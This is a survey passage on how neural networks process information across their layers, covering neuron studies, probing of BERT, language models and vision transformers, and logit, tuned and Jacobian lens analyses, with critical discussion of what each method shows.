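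Late neurons often did the reverse, called re-tokenization. For example, one neuron in the last layer was active on "st" and made "rag" more likely as the next token, which helps the model spell out "stragglers" one piece at a time. The four-stage scheme of Lad and colleagues keeps the name of the early stage but has no separate stage for re-tokenization.

Elhage and colleagues compared the pattern to the one in CNNs, but they called it "very preliminary", and they had picked examples instead of counting neurons. They later added a note that they had become more pessimistic about judging neurons by their strongest activations. A neuron that seems to respond to one kind of input when it is very active can respond to many other kinds when it is less active.

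In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied how neurons in Pythia, a family of language models, respond to 21 two-word phrases that mean something different from their separate words, such as "social security" and "prime factors". They trained probes to detect each phrase using only a few neurons, sometimes only one. Many single neurons almost perfectly distinguished a phrase from word pairs that combined one of its words with a different word.

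On a wider range of text, the same neurons responded to many unrelated phrases. When the researchers searched ten billion tokens for the strongest activations of a neuron that responds to "prime factors", 16 of the top 20 were on pieces of German words beginning with "Schönhe". Anyone labelling the neuron from those examples would have called it a detector for a few German words. The students who labelled neurons for Geva and colleagues worked from 25 examples, so they could have missed just as much.

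A model can still identify a phrase from such neurons by combining them. The sum of three neurons' activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else, because little else activated all three. Storing features in overlapping sets of neurons is called superposition. It suits phrases well, since only one two-token phrase can end at any position. The weights of the Pythia models suggest that the first quarter of the layers relies on superposition much more than the rest.

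This is nearly the opposite of InceptionV1, where researchers found the early units easiest to describe individually. The number of things to represent may explain much of the difference. AlexNet's 96 first-layer filters cover the useful patterns in a small patch of pixels, but a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion ordered pairs, and even the common pairs far outnumber the neurons in a layer.

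Neurons that seem to have a single meaning were more common in the middle layers, where Gurnee and colleagues found some for French text, US patents and the programming language Go. One was active on the word "return" only in Go code, although many other languages use the word. Setting a French neuron to zero raised the error on French text by 8 per cent in the smallest model but by only 0.2 per cent in the largest. Gurnee and colleagues stress that it is hard to prove a neuron responds to only one thing, because a search could easily miss a rare second meaning.

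### Neurons that raise or lower particular tokens

Models trained separately could end up with entirely different neurons. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) compared five copies of GPT-2 that differed only in their random starting weights, looking for neurons active on the same text in every copy. Only 1 to 5 per cent met this test, depending on the model. In the 24-layer version, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons qualified.

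These shared neurons vary with depth. Many in the first two layers respond to one token, and there are neurons for 18 of the 26 letters. Neurons that respond to the previous token are most common around layers 4 to 6. Neurons for plurals, negation and verb forms appear at all depths, so grammar isn't clearly tied to any one depth. In the later layers, almost all the shared neurons stand out for their effect on the prediction.

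To measure that effect, the researchers multiplied a neuron's output weights by the model's output matrix:

e = W_U w_out

The numbers in e show how far the neuron directly raises or lowers each token's logit when it is active. Since nobody can read through 50,000 numbers for each of thousands of neurons, they summarised the list with two statistics. If μ is the average of the numbers and σ their standard deviation, then

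skew = average of ((eᵢ − μ)/σ)³

kurtosis = average of ((eᵢ − μ)/σ)⁴

A bell curve has a skew of 0 and a kurtosis of 3. If a neuron raises the scores of 1 per cent of tokens by one unit and leaves the others alone, its effects across tokens have a skew of about +9.8 and a kurtosis of about 98, because a few values lie very far from the average. If it lowers those scores instead, the kurtosis stays the same and the skew becomes about −9.8. High kurtosis with positive skew therefore indicates a prediction neuron, which promotes a small set of tokens, and high kurtosis with negative skew indicates a suppression neuron.

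One prediction neuron in GPT-2 promotes the numbers from 1700 to 2050, which are mostly years. One suppression neuron makes tokens that contain an opening bracket less likely. Partition neurons divide the vocabulary in two, for example by making tokens that begin with a space more likely and the rest less likely.

Prediction neurons become steadily more common from about the middle of the network, and then suppression neurons suddenly outnumber them at the very end. Gurnee and colleagues found this in all five copies of the 24-layer GPT-2. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to read tokens in and to predict them, which could have produced the pattern artificially, so they repeated the analysis on five Pythia models and got largely the same result. Lad and colleagues found the same order in 16 models, but the numbers varied. In the most capable models of Microsoft's Phi family, nearly 15 per cent of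 the neurons in a layer were prediction neurons and 25 per cent suppression neurons, at least five times the density in GPT-2.

Lad and colleagues found that KL divergence drops steeply at the depth where prediction neurons become common. This is weaker evidence for a separate stage than it may seem, because both measurements use the output matrix. If late layers produce activations in a format that this matrix can decode, we should expect both measurements to change at about the same depth.

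Examining neurons through the output matrix can also miss an important one. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 with unusually large weights and almost no direct effect on any token. When they increased its activation, the final normalisation step, which rescales the vector before the prediction, shrank all the logits together. The ranking of the tokens hardly changed, but the prediction became less certain.

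Oddly, a suppression neuron that lowers the probability of years tends to be active just when the next token is a year. Gurnee and colleagues think that such neurons are active when a year is plausible but not certain, and that many somewhat unreliable promoters and suppressors together give a better estimate than any one of them.

Lad and colleagues tested this idea with words ending in "-ing". They gave the model 24-token passages, half of which ended in an "-ing" token, and recorded 32 prediction and suppression neurons just before the last token. They then used probes to predict from these neurons whether "-ing" came next. The best single neurons were suppression neurons, which did about as well as the model itself. Groups of neurons did better than single ones, and groups of prediction neurons beat the model's average accuracy.

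The result is consistent with an ensemble but doesn't establish one, because a probe that uses several neurons will usually do at least as well as a probe that uses one, whether or not the model combines those neurons the way the probe does. Comparing the probes with the model is also a little unfair, since the probes only had to classify inputs as yes or no, while the model had to predict a token from its whole vocabulary.

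Geva and colleagues found better evidence that neurons work jointly by measuring the model as it ran. A typical piece of text activated between 10 and 50 per cent of the neurons in a layer. In at least 68 per cent of cases, the token that the layer as a whole promoted most differed from the top token of every single neuron in it. This was true at every depth, so it doesn't distinguish one stage from another.

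### Features that carry over from layer to layer

The directions that sparse autoencoders learn, called features, are an alternative to single neurons, which may often be the wrong thing to label. These features follow roughly the same order. *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) describes early features as often marking simple properties of words, such as their first letter, and later ones as more high-level and more involved in steering the model's behaviour. *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025) credits a similar observation to a 2021 study by Yun and colleagues. Both papers give this as background, not as their own finding.

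Researchers usually train a separate autoencoder for each layer, so they have to work out which features correspond across layers. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (Balcells and Lerner, 2024) linked features in neighbouring layers when their activity was correlated. Many features passed through from one layer to the next. Some behaved roughly like logical combinations of earlier features, some became more specialised, and some had no close match in the next layer. *Analyze Feature Flow* cites a finding by Balagansky and colleagues that most features in the residual stream change relatively little across layers.

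A feature in the residual stream stays there until a layer removes it, so we should expect neighbouring layers to share most features even if each layer does something quite different from the last. The stream shows everything that has accumulated, while neurons show what a single layer adds. The apparent gradual drift between neighbouring layers is therefore evidence against a series of stages only if features also turn over at about the same rate throughout the network.

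The matching is also imperfect. A feature may seem to disappear only because the next autoencoder didn't learn it. *Mechanistic Permutability* (2024), which matches features by comparing the autoencoders' weights, reports that the number of features active at once affects the results, and that matching them all becomes harder when more than about 100 are active. The work on autoencoders so far makes sharp boundaries between stages unlikely, but it is compatible with the loose boundaries that Lad and colleagues claim.

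### A difference in models or in description

Early neurons in language models are mostly known by the text that activates them, and late ones by the tokens they make more or less likely. In image networks, units at every depth are mostly known by what activates them. Some of this difference comes from what researchers chose to measure. Geva and colleagues labelled neurons in the last layer of a language model by their input and found patterns there too. In vision, Bau, Zhu and colleagues studied the output of late units by removing some and measuring how well the network still recognised ski resorts.

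The ski resort example also shows why people working on image networks rarely needed a second description. The difference comes from what the models learn to predict. An image label describes something already in the picture, so what activates a late unit is usually a good guide to the answer it supports. A language model predicts a token that isn't in the text yet. If we know only that a neuron is active on "st", we can't tell that it helps the model write "stragglers", because many words contain those letters.

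Geva and colleagues measured how often the two descriptions of a neuron agree by comparing the token its output weights promote most with the token that followed in its single strongest example. In layers 1 to 10 the two almost never matched. From layer 11 the rate rose to 3.5 per cent, which is low but thousands of times higher than chance. The test is strict because it uses only one token and one example per neuron. One neuron in layer 15 promotes the word "part", which came next in 92 per cent of its top 50 examples, including one that ended with "in large".

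Early neurons can affect the output despite the near-zero agreement in early layers. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) measured how predictions change when shared neurons are set to zero, and its results suggest that the early ones are particularly important. Their effects have to pass through all the later layers, which the output matrix can't show. Researchers can sometimes identify such an effect. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron in layer 4 of GPT-2 that partly switches off an attention component in layer 5. This finding describes an early neuron by what it does, but it took a separate search, whereas a single multiplication gives any neuron's direct effect on the prediction.

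Late neurons seem to be about output partly because the easiest measurement, a neuron's effect on the predicted tokens, works in late layers. It works there because a neuron in the last layer of a language model can influence only the prediction at its own position, so its effect on the tokens fully describes what it does. The same is true of the last units in an image classifier and their effect on the labels.

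## What probes can read at each layer

Labelling units one at a time misses information that is spread over many of them. A probe can find this information because it draws on all the units of a layer at once.

To make one, researchers freeze a trained network, run labelled examples through it and save the vector h that a chosen layer produces for each example. They then train a small classifier on the saved vectors. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes a weighted sum

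score = w·h + b

where w holds one weight per unit and b is a constant. A probe for nouns, for instance, learns weights that give nouns a positive score and other words a negative one. If it also sorts the words of new sentences correctly, then a weighted sum is enough to read nouns from that layer. Repeating this at every layer gives a curve of accuracy against depth.

The curve measures how easily a simple rule can read a property, not how much information the layer holds. A photograph's pixels already contain everything a network could work out from them about distances in the scene, so a layer can only lose information or put it into a form that a weighted sum can use.

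A successful probe also doesn't show that the network uses the property. The residual stream can carry an early layer's output past many later layers that don't use it. Researchers have to interfere with the network, for example by removing layers, to test whether it uses the property.

A probe may also memorise the answers. If "walked" appears often in the training examples, always labelled as past tense, the probe may just learn the label for that word. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed the control task in 2019 to check for this. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) applied it by giving every distinct word a random label, which stayed the same wherever the word occurred, and training an identical probe on those labels. Because the labels are random, the probe can succeed only by memorising them. Selectivity is the real probe's accuracy minus the control probe's accuracy,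 so a probe that scores 95 per cent on the real task and 50 per cent on the control has a selectivity of 45 points.

### The pipeline in BERT

The best-known probing result for language concerns BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018. BERT learns to fill in words blanked out of a text, so each position can draw on the words before and after it. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, asked whether BERT's layers follow the same order as the fixed series of steps that older language software used to analyse text.

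That software first labelled parts of speech, then parsed the sentence to work out how its words group into phrases and depend on one another. It next identified named entities (people, places, organisations), and then semantic roles, meaning who did what to whom. Finally, it resolved coreference, working out whether two expressions, such as "Marie Curie" and "she", refer to the same person. Tenney and colleagues used eight tasks that covered these steps and two other kinds of relation between words.

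For each task they trained a series of cumulative probes. The first had only the word vectors that enter the network, which count as layer 0. The second could also use layer 1, the third layers 1 and 2, and so on. The gain Δₗ is the improvement in score when layer l becomes available, and the expected layer is the average of the layer numbers, weighted by the gains:

expected layer = Σₗ l × Δₗ / Σₗ Δₗ

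Suppose a four-layer model gave these results (the figures are invented):

| Layers available | 0 | 0–1 | 0–2 | 0–3 | 0–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 80% | 86% | 89% | 90% |
| Gain in points | – | 10 | 6 | 3 | 1 |

The gains add up to 20, and the expected layer is (1×10 + 2×6 + 3×3 + 4×1)/20 = 1.75. The formula doesn't include the 70 per cent that the probe reached before any layer had run, so a task that is nearly solved at the start can have a late expected layer if the few remaining examples need many layers.

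The second statistic, the centre of gravity, comes from a probe that can use every layer and learns a weight sₗ for each, with the weights adding up to one. It is calculated as Σₗ l × sₗ. If the weights for layers 0 to 4 in the invented model were 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.2, the centre of gravity would be 2.5, well above the expected layer of 1.75 for the same task.

Tenney and colleagues found that the tasks appeared across BERT's layers in the same order as in the old software, from parts of speech to coreference. But the two statistics gave very different depths. *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* reports that in the 24-layer version of BERT, the gains were highest in layers 1 to 7, while the mixing weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Easy examples probably explain part of the difference. A rough guess is enough to get them right, which shifts the gains towards the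 early layers, but the most useful single layer for reading the property may come much later. It isn't clear which of these depths should count as the one where BERT "does" parsing.

On average, the probes identified entities at earlier layers than roles, but individual sentences didn't always follow that order. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes had settled on Toronto's role, as the one being beaten, by layer 2 or 3, while its entity label was still changing from a place to an organisation (the team) in layers 3 to 7. "China today blacked out a cnn interview" did follow the average order. The label for "today" changed from a date to an organisation around layers 4 and 5, as if China Today were a broadcaster, and the probes didn't label it as the one doing the blacking out until layers 6 to 9.

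### How far the order holds

Tasks differ in how much text they span as well as in their linguistic level. An entity's name is usually a few words long, while "she" may be thirty words from the name it refers to. In *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021) suspected that this distance partly explained the order of tasks across layers. They defined an example's context length as the distance between the first and last tokens that the task involves, and computed expected layers for seven of the tasks in the 12-layer BERT.

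Slobodkin and colleagues found that the expected layer for coreference, semantic roles, grammatical dependencies and relation classification rose as they included longer examples. Dependencies had a lower expected layer than entities at every range of lengths, but a higher one when dependencies spanning nine tokens or more were compared with entities spanning three to five. A test set with mostly long dependencies and short entities would therefore give the wrong impression that BERT handles entities first.

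Varying the mix of lengths for each task could produce 196 different rankings of the seven tasks. Seven tasks can be ranked in 5,040 ways, so the measurements still excluded about 96 per cent of the possible rankings. Some pairs of tasks kept the same order whatever the mix, while the order of others, such as the two kinds of relation, depended on it.

In 2022, Jingcheng Niu, Wenjie Lu and Gerald Penn re-examined the probing evidence and found that it didn't conclusively support a pipeline-like separation of layers. Their own probe also took account of token positions, random seeds and the stage of training, and it showed stronger regularities in these than in layer depth alone.

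Slobodkin and colleagues reproduced the original measurements. On standard test sets, BERT does need fewer layers, on average, before a probe can read parts of speech than before it can read coreference. These results don't establish that BERT finishes one kind of analysis before it starts the next, or that the kind of analysis determines the depth. The effect of context length suggests that some of the apparent progression from grammar to meaning is a progression from shorter to longer spans of text.

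### Newer language models

BERT is small, old and not autoregressive, but Li and Subramani probed 25 models, 21 of them autoregressive. They tested whether linear probes could read a word's base form ("walk" for "walked") and its inflection, such as past tense or plural. For English, accuracy on inflection was about 0.9 to 1.0 at every depth, while accuracy on the base form started at 0.8 to 1.0 and declined in later layers. The decline was steepest in Turkish, from 0.95 to 0.25.

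The inflection probes passed the control test, with a selectivity of 0.4 to 0.6. For base forms, selectivity was close to zero, which Li and Subramani take as a sign that the probes relied on surface correlations. Near-zero selectivity is perhaps unsurprising here, because learning that "went" belongs to "go" largely means memorising which label goes with which word. Li and Subramani also acknowledge that the comparison is uneven, since there are far more base forms than inflections to choose from and rare words caused many of the errors.

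They also trained more flexible probes, with a small MLP in place of the weighted sum. These read base forms slightly more accurately but were less selective, so some of the extra accuracy came from memorising.

The curve for inflection is flat, so inflection is hard to assign to one stage of a pipeline. Grammatical properties of whole clauses seem to behave similarly. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) compared types of clause in 13 autoregressive models. The contrast between finite clauses, which have a tensed verb, and a simpler "bare" type was statistically significant in a median of 94 per cent of a model's layers. The lowest figure was 63 per cent, in the smallest Gemma-3 model. A subtler contrast, between infinitival and bare clauses, was weaker and more confined to particular layers. Significance at nearly every layer makes it difficult to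 assign syntax to one part of the network, although the contrast may not be equally strong at each layer.

Meaning seems to have a more definite location. In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) studied DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion weights, by comparing sentence vectors directly instead of training probes. They made about 2,000 pairs of English sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech but unrelated meanings, such as "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush". They also paired sentences with paraphrases. Their similarity score measures whether sentences that are close neighbours in one set have partners that are close neighbours in the other. It is 0 for unrelated sets and 1 for a perfect match.

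For the pairs with matching syntax, similarity stayed above 0.7 in every layer when the researchers kept the tokens in order. For the paraphrases, it was low in the early layers, high in the central ones, and clearly fell again only at the last layer. Some of this follows from the design, because paraphrases use different words and word order, so their vectors are bound to differ at first, whereas sentences with matching syntax already match on the surface. Even so, by the central layers the model gives similar vectors to differently worded sentences with the same meaning.

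To separate the two kinds of information, Acevedo and colleagues averaged the vectors of many sentences with the same syntax. The average, s, should keep what the sentences share and blur the rest. They then removed from each sentence vector x the part that points along s:

x′ = x − (x·s / |s|²) s

This lowered the syntactic similarity a lot. They did the same for meaning, using the average of a sentence's translations into six languages. Removing meaning barely changed syntactic similarity, but removing syntax affected semantic similarity more. The researchers see their results as partial support for the older pipeline. Syntax and meaning are clearest in overlapping layers, but the meaning signal builds up later.

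### Transfer and probing in image networks

In an early study from 2014, Jason Yosinski and colleagues used a method close to probing on image networks. They trained eight-layer CNNs on half of ImageNet's classes, copied the first few layers into a new network, froze them, and trained the remaining layers on the other half of the classes. (A linear probe uses a single weighted sum in place of those remaining layers.) The first two layers worked almost as well for the new classes as for the old ones, but performance dropped as the researchers copied more layers.

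Part of that drop had nothing to do with the new classes, because it also appeared when they froze the copied layers and retrained the rest on the original classes. Neighbouring layers in the middle of the network had adapted to each other, and retraining didn't restore that fit. The rest of the drop was larger for layers closer to the output, because those layers were more specialised for the original labels. This doesn't show whether their features were also more complex.

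Probes can instead test for particular properties. *From Edges to Depth* (Sanghavi, 2026) probed a 12-layer ViT trained only to label images. The probes tested whether the vector of each 16-pixel patch encoded the presence of a boundary that human annotators had drawn, and the patch's scene depth, which is the average distance from the camera to the surfaces in it. Detecting a boundary depends mostly on contrast with neighbouring patches, whereas judging distance requires cues from across the picture, such as perspective and the relative size of objects.

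Average precision measures how well the boundary probe ranks patches. It is 1 when every boundary patch ranks above every non-boundary patch. For scene depth, the table gives the average error in metres, so lower is better.

| Layer | Boundaries: average precision | Scene depth: error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.456 | 1.127 m |
| 3 | 0.817 | 1.076 m |
| 5 | 0.833 | 0.875 m |
| 6 | 0.832 | 0.878 m |
| 8 | 0.803 | 0.875 m |
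| 12 | 0.617 | 0.992 m |

Sanghavi's central claim is that probes read boundaries best at layer 5 and scene depth best at layer 8, which would put the local property two to three layers before the global one. Probes on a ViT with random weights did no better than about 0.60 for boundaries and 1.07 metres for depth, so any performance beyond that comes from training.

The peaks are weak evidence for that gap. The depth error is the same at layers 5 and 8, to the precision reported. The gap also disappears with MLP probes, where depth was most readable at layer 6 and boundaries at layers 6 and 7. The rise of the two curves is stronger evidence. By layer 3, the boundary probe had made about 96 per cent of its total improvement over layer 0, and the depth probe only about 20 per cent. By layer 4, the depth probe had made 95 per cent of its improvement, with its error down to 0.887 metres. Boundaries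 therefore become readable before scene depth in this model, but apparently only by about one layer.

Sanghavi also tried to check whether the probes had found something real by removing the probe's direction w from every vector, using the same kind of subtraction as Acevedo and colleagues. The depth error rose by 49 to 165 per cent, depending on the layer. Removing a random direction changed it by less than 1 per cent at most layers. Sanghavi calls this the strongest single result but concedes that it shows only that the direction matters to the probe.

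The result is weaker than that concession implies. The probe computes w·h + b, so removing the part of h along w makes the output b for every patch, whatever the network has learned. A random direction in 768 dimensions is almost at right angles to w, so removing it hardly changes the output. Removing the part along w raised the error by 153 per cent even at layer 0, where the probe could read little about depth. Li and Subramani's attempt to change a word's inflection by shifting its vector has a similar limitation, because they judged success by the probe's output and not by what the model then wrote.

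Another experiment swapped only the depth component between the images in 20 pairs and tracked the effect with the probes of later layers. After a swap at layer 8, 76 per cent of the effect remained one layer later, compared with 12 per cent after a swap at layer 1. Sanghavi concludes that the network partly recomputes depth at each layer. But the same decay would appear if the information lay in a different direction at each layer, since every layer has its own probe.

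The study covers one model and used only 200 training images for boundaries and 675 for depth, and the depth images were all indoor scenes. Sanghavi explains the decline at the end by saying that the last layer discards spatial detail in favour of the label, but there is another possible explanation. This type of ViT usually predicts the label from an extra vector that doesn't belong to any patch, and the probes didn't use that vector. In that case, the model doesn't use the patch vectors after the last layer, so training does little to keep them in a form that probes can read.

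Models trained differently may well show a different pattern in their last layers. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Before Answering*, varied the layer from which two vision-language models take their image vectors and measured how well the models answered questions. Across seven benchmarks, the best layer ranged from 20 to 23 of 24 in one model and from 23 to 27 of 27 in the other. For questions about depth and distance, the second model did best with the last layer. These scores are for whole systems and depend on much more than what a weighted sum can read, but they show that spatial information isn't always lost near the end.

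### Comparing the curves

In both domains, properties that depend on a small part of the input tend to become readable before those that depend on more of it. Relations between words become readable at later layers of BERT when the words are further apart, and object boundaries become readable in the ViT slightly before distances from the camera. Both models are transformers, which can attend to the whole input at every layer, so the architecture doesn't force this order. The results are mainly about how much of the input a property depends on, rather than how complex it is. A surface's distance from the camera isn't obviously more complex than an object's boundary, which annotators often draw using their knowledge of what the object is.

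The late layers look different in the two domains partly because of how the researchers built their probes. Tenney and colleagues gave each probe all the earlier layers too, so it could still read information that had faded from a later layer. Their curves could therefore show when a property became readable but not when it stopped being readable. Sanghavi probed each layer separately, as did Li and Subramani, and in both studies some information about the input at a single position faded with depth. Boundaries faded in the ViT, and base forms faded in the language models. Inflection also describes the current word, but it stays readable to the end, perhaps because the grammar of one word limits what the next can be.

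## Predictions read out before the last layer

A probe for past tense or scene depth tests for a property the researcher chose in advance. The logit lens requires no such choice, because it translates each layer's internal state into the model's own form of output, a list of probabilities for the next token. A writer known as nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020 and found that GPT-2's early predictions moved fairly steadily towards the final one. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues showed in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) that the method fails on several other models, and they proposed a more reliable version.

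### Two ways to read a layer

If hₗ is the vector after layer l, W the output matrix and norm the rescaling that the model applies just before its prediction, then

logit lens(hₗ) = softmax(W norm(hₗ))

The final vector is hₗ plus whatever the remaining layers add, so the logit lens gives the prediction the model would make if those layers added nothing. This can mislead in two ways. The remaining layers may add much the same thing to every vector, in which case treating their contribution as zero is a poor approximation. An early layer may also use a different basis from the output, storing the same information along different directions. If a researcher applies the output matrix before later layers convert this information to the output basis, those directions match the wrong tokens.

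The tuned lens corrects for both problems with a constant vector bₗ and a matrix Aₗ, which researchers train separately for each layer:

tuned lens(hₗ) = logit lens(Aₗhₗ + bₗ)

This example uses an invented model with three layers and a vocabulary of four tokens: "cat", "dog", "fox" and "the". Each of its vectors has four numbers. To keep the arithmetic short, the output matrix leaves the vectors unchanged and there is no rescaling, so each number is the logit of one token. The last column gives the KL divergence from the final distribution.

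| Layer | Vector | Probabilities (cat, dog, fox, the) | Entropy | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1.95 | 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.70 | 0.94 | 1.02 |
| 2 | 3.81, 0.69, 0.69, 0 | 0.90, 0.04, 0.04, 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 1.79, 0.69, 0, 0 | 0.60, 0.20, 0.10, 0.10 | 1.09 | 0 |

At layer 2, "cat" is already the top prediction, as in the final output, but its probability is too high. Layer 3 lowers its logit by about 2, and the entropy rises while the KL divergence falls to zero.

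Suppose layer 1 stores its support for "cat" in the fourth position, and layer 2 moves it to the first. Under the logit lens, the model then seems to predict "the" after layer 1. Swapping those two positions with a matrix A₁ gives probabilities of 0.70, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.10 and lowers the KL divergence at layer 1 from 1.02 to 0.05, while the entropy stays at 0.94. A researcher with only the logit lens would wrongly conclude that the prediction of "cat" first formed in layer 2.

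Belrose and colleagues found that, on a sample text, the logit lens gave no sensible predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top token in more than half the layers was often the one the model had just read. They also averaged each token's probability over a large body of text. At most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens averages differed from those of the final layer by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence. By comparison, the final-layer averages of two Pythia models, one with 160 million weights and one with 12 billion, differed by only 0.0068 bits.

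To train Aₗ and bₗ, Belrose and colleagues froze the model and minimised the KL divergence between its final distribution and the lens's output. The lens learns to match the model's prediction rather than the actual next word, so it is less likely to pick up information that the model doesn't use. Its predictions were much less biased and more accurate. A lens trained on one layer usually worked almost as well on neighbouring layers, so the basis seems to change gradually.

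A trained lens is a kind of probe, so it could rely on directions that the model ignores. Belrose and colleagues searched for the directions whose removal changed the lens's output most, then removed the same directions from the vectors inside the running model. At layer 18 of a Pythia model with 410 million weights, the two effects had a rank correlation of 0.89, where 1 would mean the same order. This is a better check of whether the model uses those directions than measuring the effect on the probe alone.

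### Late layers sharpen some predictions and flatten others

Lad and colleagues used logit lens measurements to support their last two stages. In GPT-2, Pythia and Phi models, the KL divergence between the intermediate layers' predictions and the final output barely fell in the first half of the network and then dropped steeply. The drop was more gradual in Phi-1, which has fewer neurons that promote particular tokens than the other Phi models. In some Pythia models, the divergence fell faster over the last tenth of the layers.

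A flat curve in the first half can mean that the model has made little progress towards a prediction, or that it already has one in a format the output matrix can't decode. Belrose and colleagues applied the tuned lens to models including the Pythia family and found that predictions tended to improve with every layer and converge smoothly. So some of the sudden change halfway through is probably a change of format. That would still be a real difference between early and late layers, but it is weaker evidence that the model only starts to turn features into a prediction at that point.

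The KL divergence from the final output must be zero at the last layer in any model, so only the way it falls across the earlier layers can support a theory of stages.

That shape varies. Hu (2026), in *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation*, applied the logit lens to six newer open models while they wrote replies to nine prompts. In the two models whose curves the paper plots, gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3-8B, the KL divergence fell gradually. Hu also recorded each token's settling layer, the layer from which the top prediction no longer changes. In gpt-oss-20B, 85 per cent of tokens settled in the last quarter of the network. More than half did so in every other model except Llama-3.1-8B, where 33 per cent did. Llama-3.1-8B was the only model not trained further after pretraining, and it tended to get stuck repeating itself. One run of 2,048 tokens contained only 45 different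 ones. Repetitive text is easy to predict, which may explain part of the early settling.

The entropy of the early predictions first rose and then fell, and most of the fall came in the middle of the network, before the top token had settled. Hu calculated the entropy from only the 256 most likely tokens at each layer, so it leaves out the less likely ones. The distribution can therefore concentrate on a few tokens before the final prediction ranks first. If "sharpening" means concentrating the distribution, much of it happens well before the last layers, which in many cases still change the answer.

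The effect of the last layers on entropy differs between models. Lad and colleagues found that entropy sometimes increased in the final layers of Pythia models, which they interpret as a correction of overconfident predictions, like layer 3 in the invented model. They attribute both increases and decreases to suppression neurons, which can sharpen the distribution by making the alternatives less likely or flatten it by making the top prediction less likely. The later name for the last stage, "residual calibration", therefore fits the lens results better than "residual sharpening", which describes only the decreases in entropy.

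### Common words in the early layers

*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* used the tuned lens to examine what, if anything, early layers predict in four models as they continued passages from Wikipedia. The ten most frequent tokens make up about a quarter of that text. After the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, one of those ten was the top prediction for more than 75 per cent of passages, compared with about a third at the last layer. Roughly 80 per cent of these early predictions had changed by the last layer. When the first layer's top token came from outside the hundred most frequent, it almost always changed.

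According to the paper, early layers have gathered little context, so the model falls back on word frequencies, the best guide when nothing else is known. However, the tuned lens could favour common words even if an early vector contained no usable information. Training would then push the lens to output the average of the model's final distributions every time, and the top token in that average is a very common word.

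To test for such a bias, the researchers compared the probability that the lens gives to frequent tokens at each layer with the probability from the final layer, and found them similar. A lens that always gave the average distribution would also pass this test, so it doesn't rule out a bias. They also retrained the lens so that the most frequent token affected its training a thousand times less often, and that token still dominated the early predictions. This is stronger evidence that early vectors favour common words, but it doesn't show that later layers start from those words and revise them, which is what "guess" and "refine" imply.

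The same problem affects one of the paper's main results about easy and hard words. When the final prediction was a determiner such as "the", it first became the top-ranked word around layer 5 of 32, while nouns, verbs and adjectives took until about layer 20. A lens that ranks "the" highly by default will match the final prediction in early layers whenever that prediction is "the".

Frequency is less likely to explain the results on facts. When Pythia-6.9B completed a sentence with a three-token answer, such as "New York City", the first token emerged around layer 27 on average, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12. "City" is much easier to predict than "New" once "New York" is already in the text, though it isn't a simpler idea. The number of layers a token needs seems to depend on how predictable it is, which can be quite different from how abstract it is.

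In an experiment without a lens, the researchers ran a model on a question about whether a text was positive or negative, saved the vector at the position of the answer, and inserted it at the same layer while the model answered a multiple-choice question with options A to D. The model still answered with a letter when the swap was at an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when it was beyond roughly the middle layers. This change occurred close to the layer where the permitted answers first filled the top ranks under the tuned lens. By that depth, the vector evidently determines what kind of answer the model will give, even if the choice between the options is still open.

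### A lens for words the model might say later

In July 2026, Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which mainly examines its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 and introduces a third lens. Researchers train the tuned lens to match the final prediction, so when they apply it to the middle of a network, it tends to skip intermediate results and give the answer those results lead to. The new lens is based on cause and effect instead.

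The researchers calculated how a tiny change to the vector at layer l and position t would alter the final vector at that position and at all later ones. These effects form a matrix of derivatives, called a Jacobian. They averaged it over positions and a thousand prompts:

Jₗ = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(l, t), over all t′ ≥ t

Jacobian lens(hₗ) = softmax(W norm(Jₗhₗ))

If Jₗ left every vector unchanged, this would be the logit lens. Since the average includes later positions, the top tokens are words that the vector makes the model more likely to produce at some point, not necessarily next. Averaging over many prompts removes effects specific to one context.

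One prompt asked the model to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". At the token "ook" in "crookedly", the early readouts included "arithmetic" and "math". Later layers gave "nine", the value of 3², and then "seven", the answer. In the last few layers the readout switched to "edly", the next piece of the word the model had to write.

The directions that the lens finds also affect what the model writes. After the model had been asked to think of a sport and had settled on soccer, the researchers swapped the directions for "Soccer" and "Rugby", and the model answered "Rugby". In another test, they removed the ten strongest lens directions at each position in a range of layers. With the widest range, accuracy on two-step reasoning questions fell to nearly zero, while most predictions on ordinary text were far less affected. The words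 in the middle layers are therefore more than early predictions of the next token.

The study places this content in a band from about 38 to 92 per cent of the way through the network. Before the band, the readouts are mostly noise. Inside it, the same word tends to rank first across neighbouring positions, so the content lasts longer than a single token. After the band, the readouts quickly converge on the next token.

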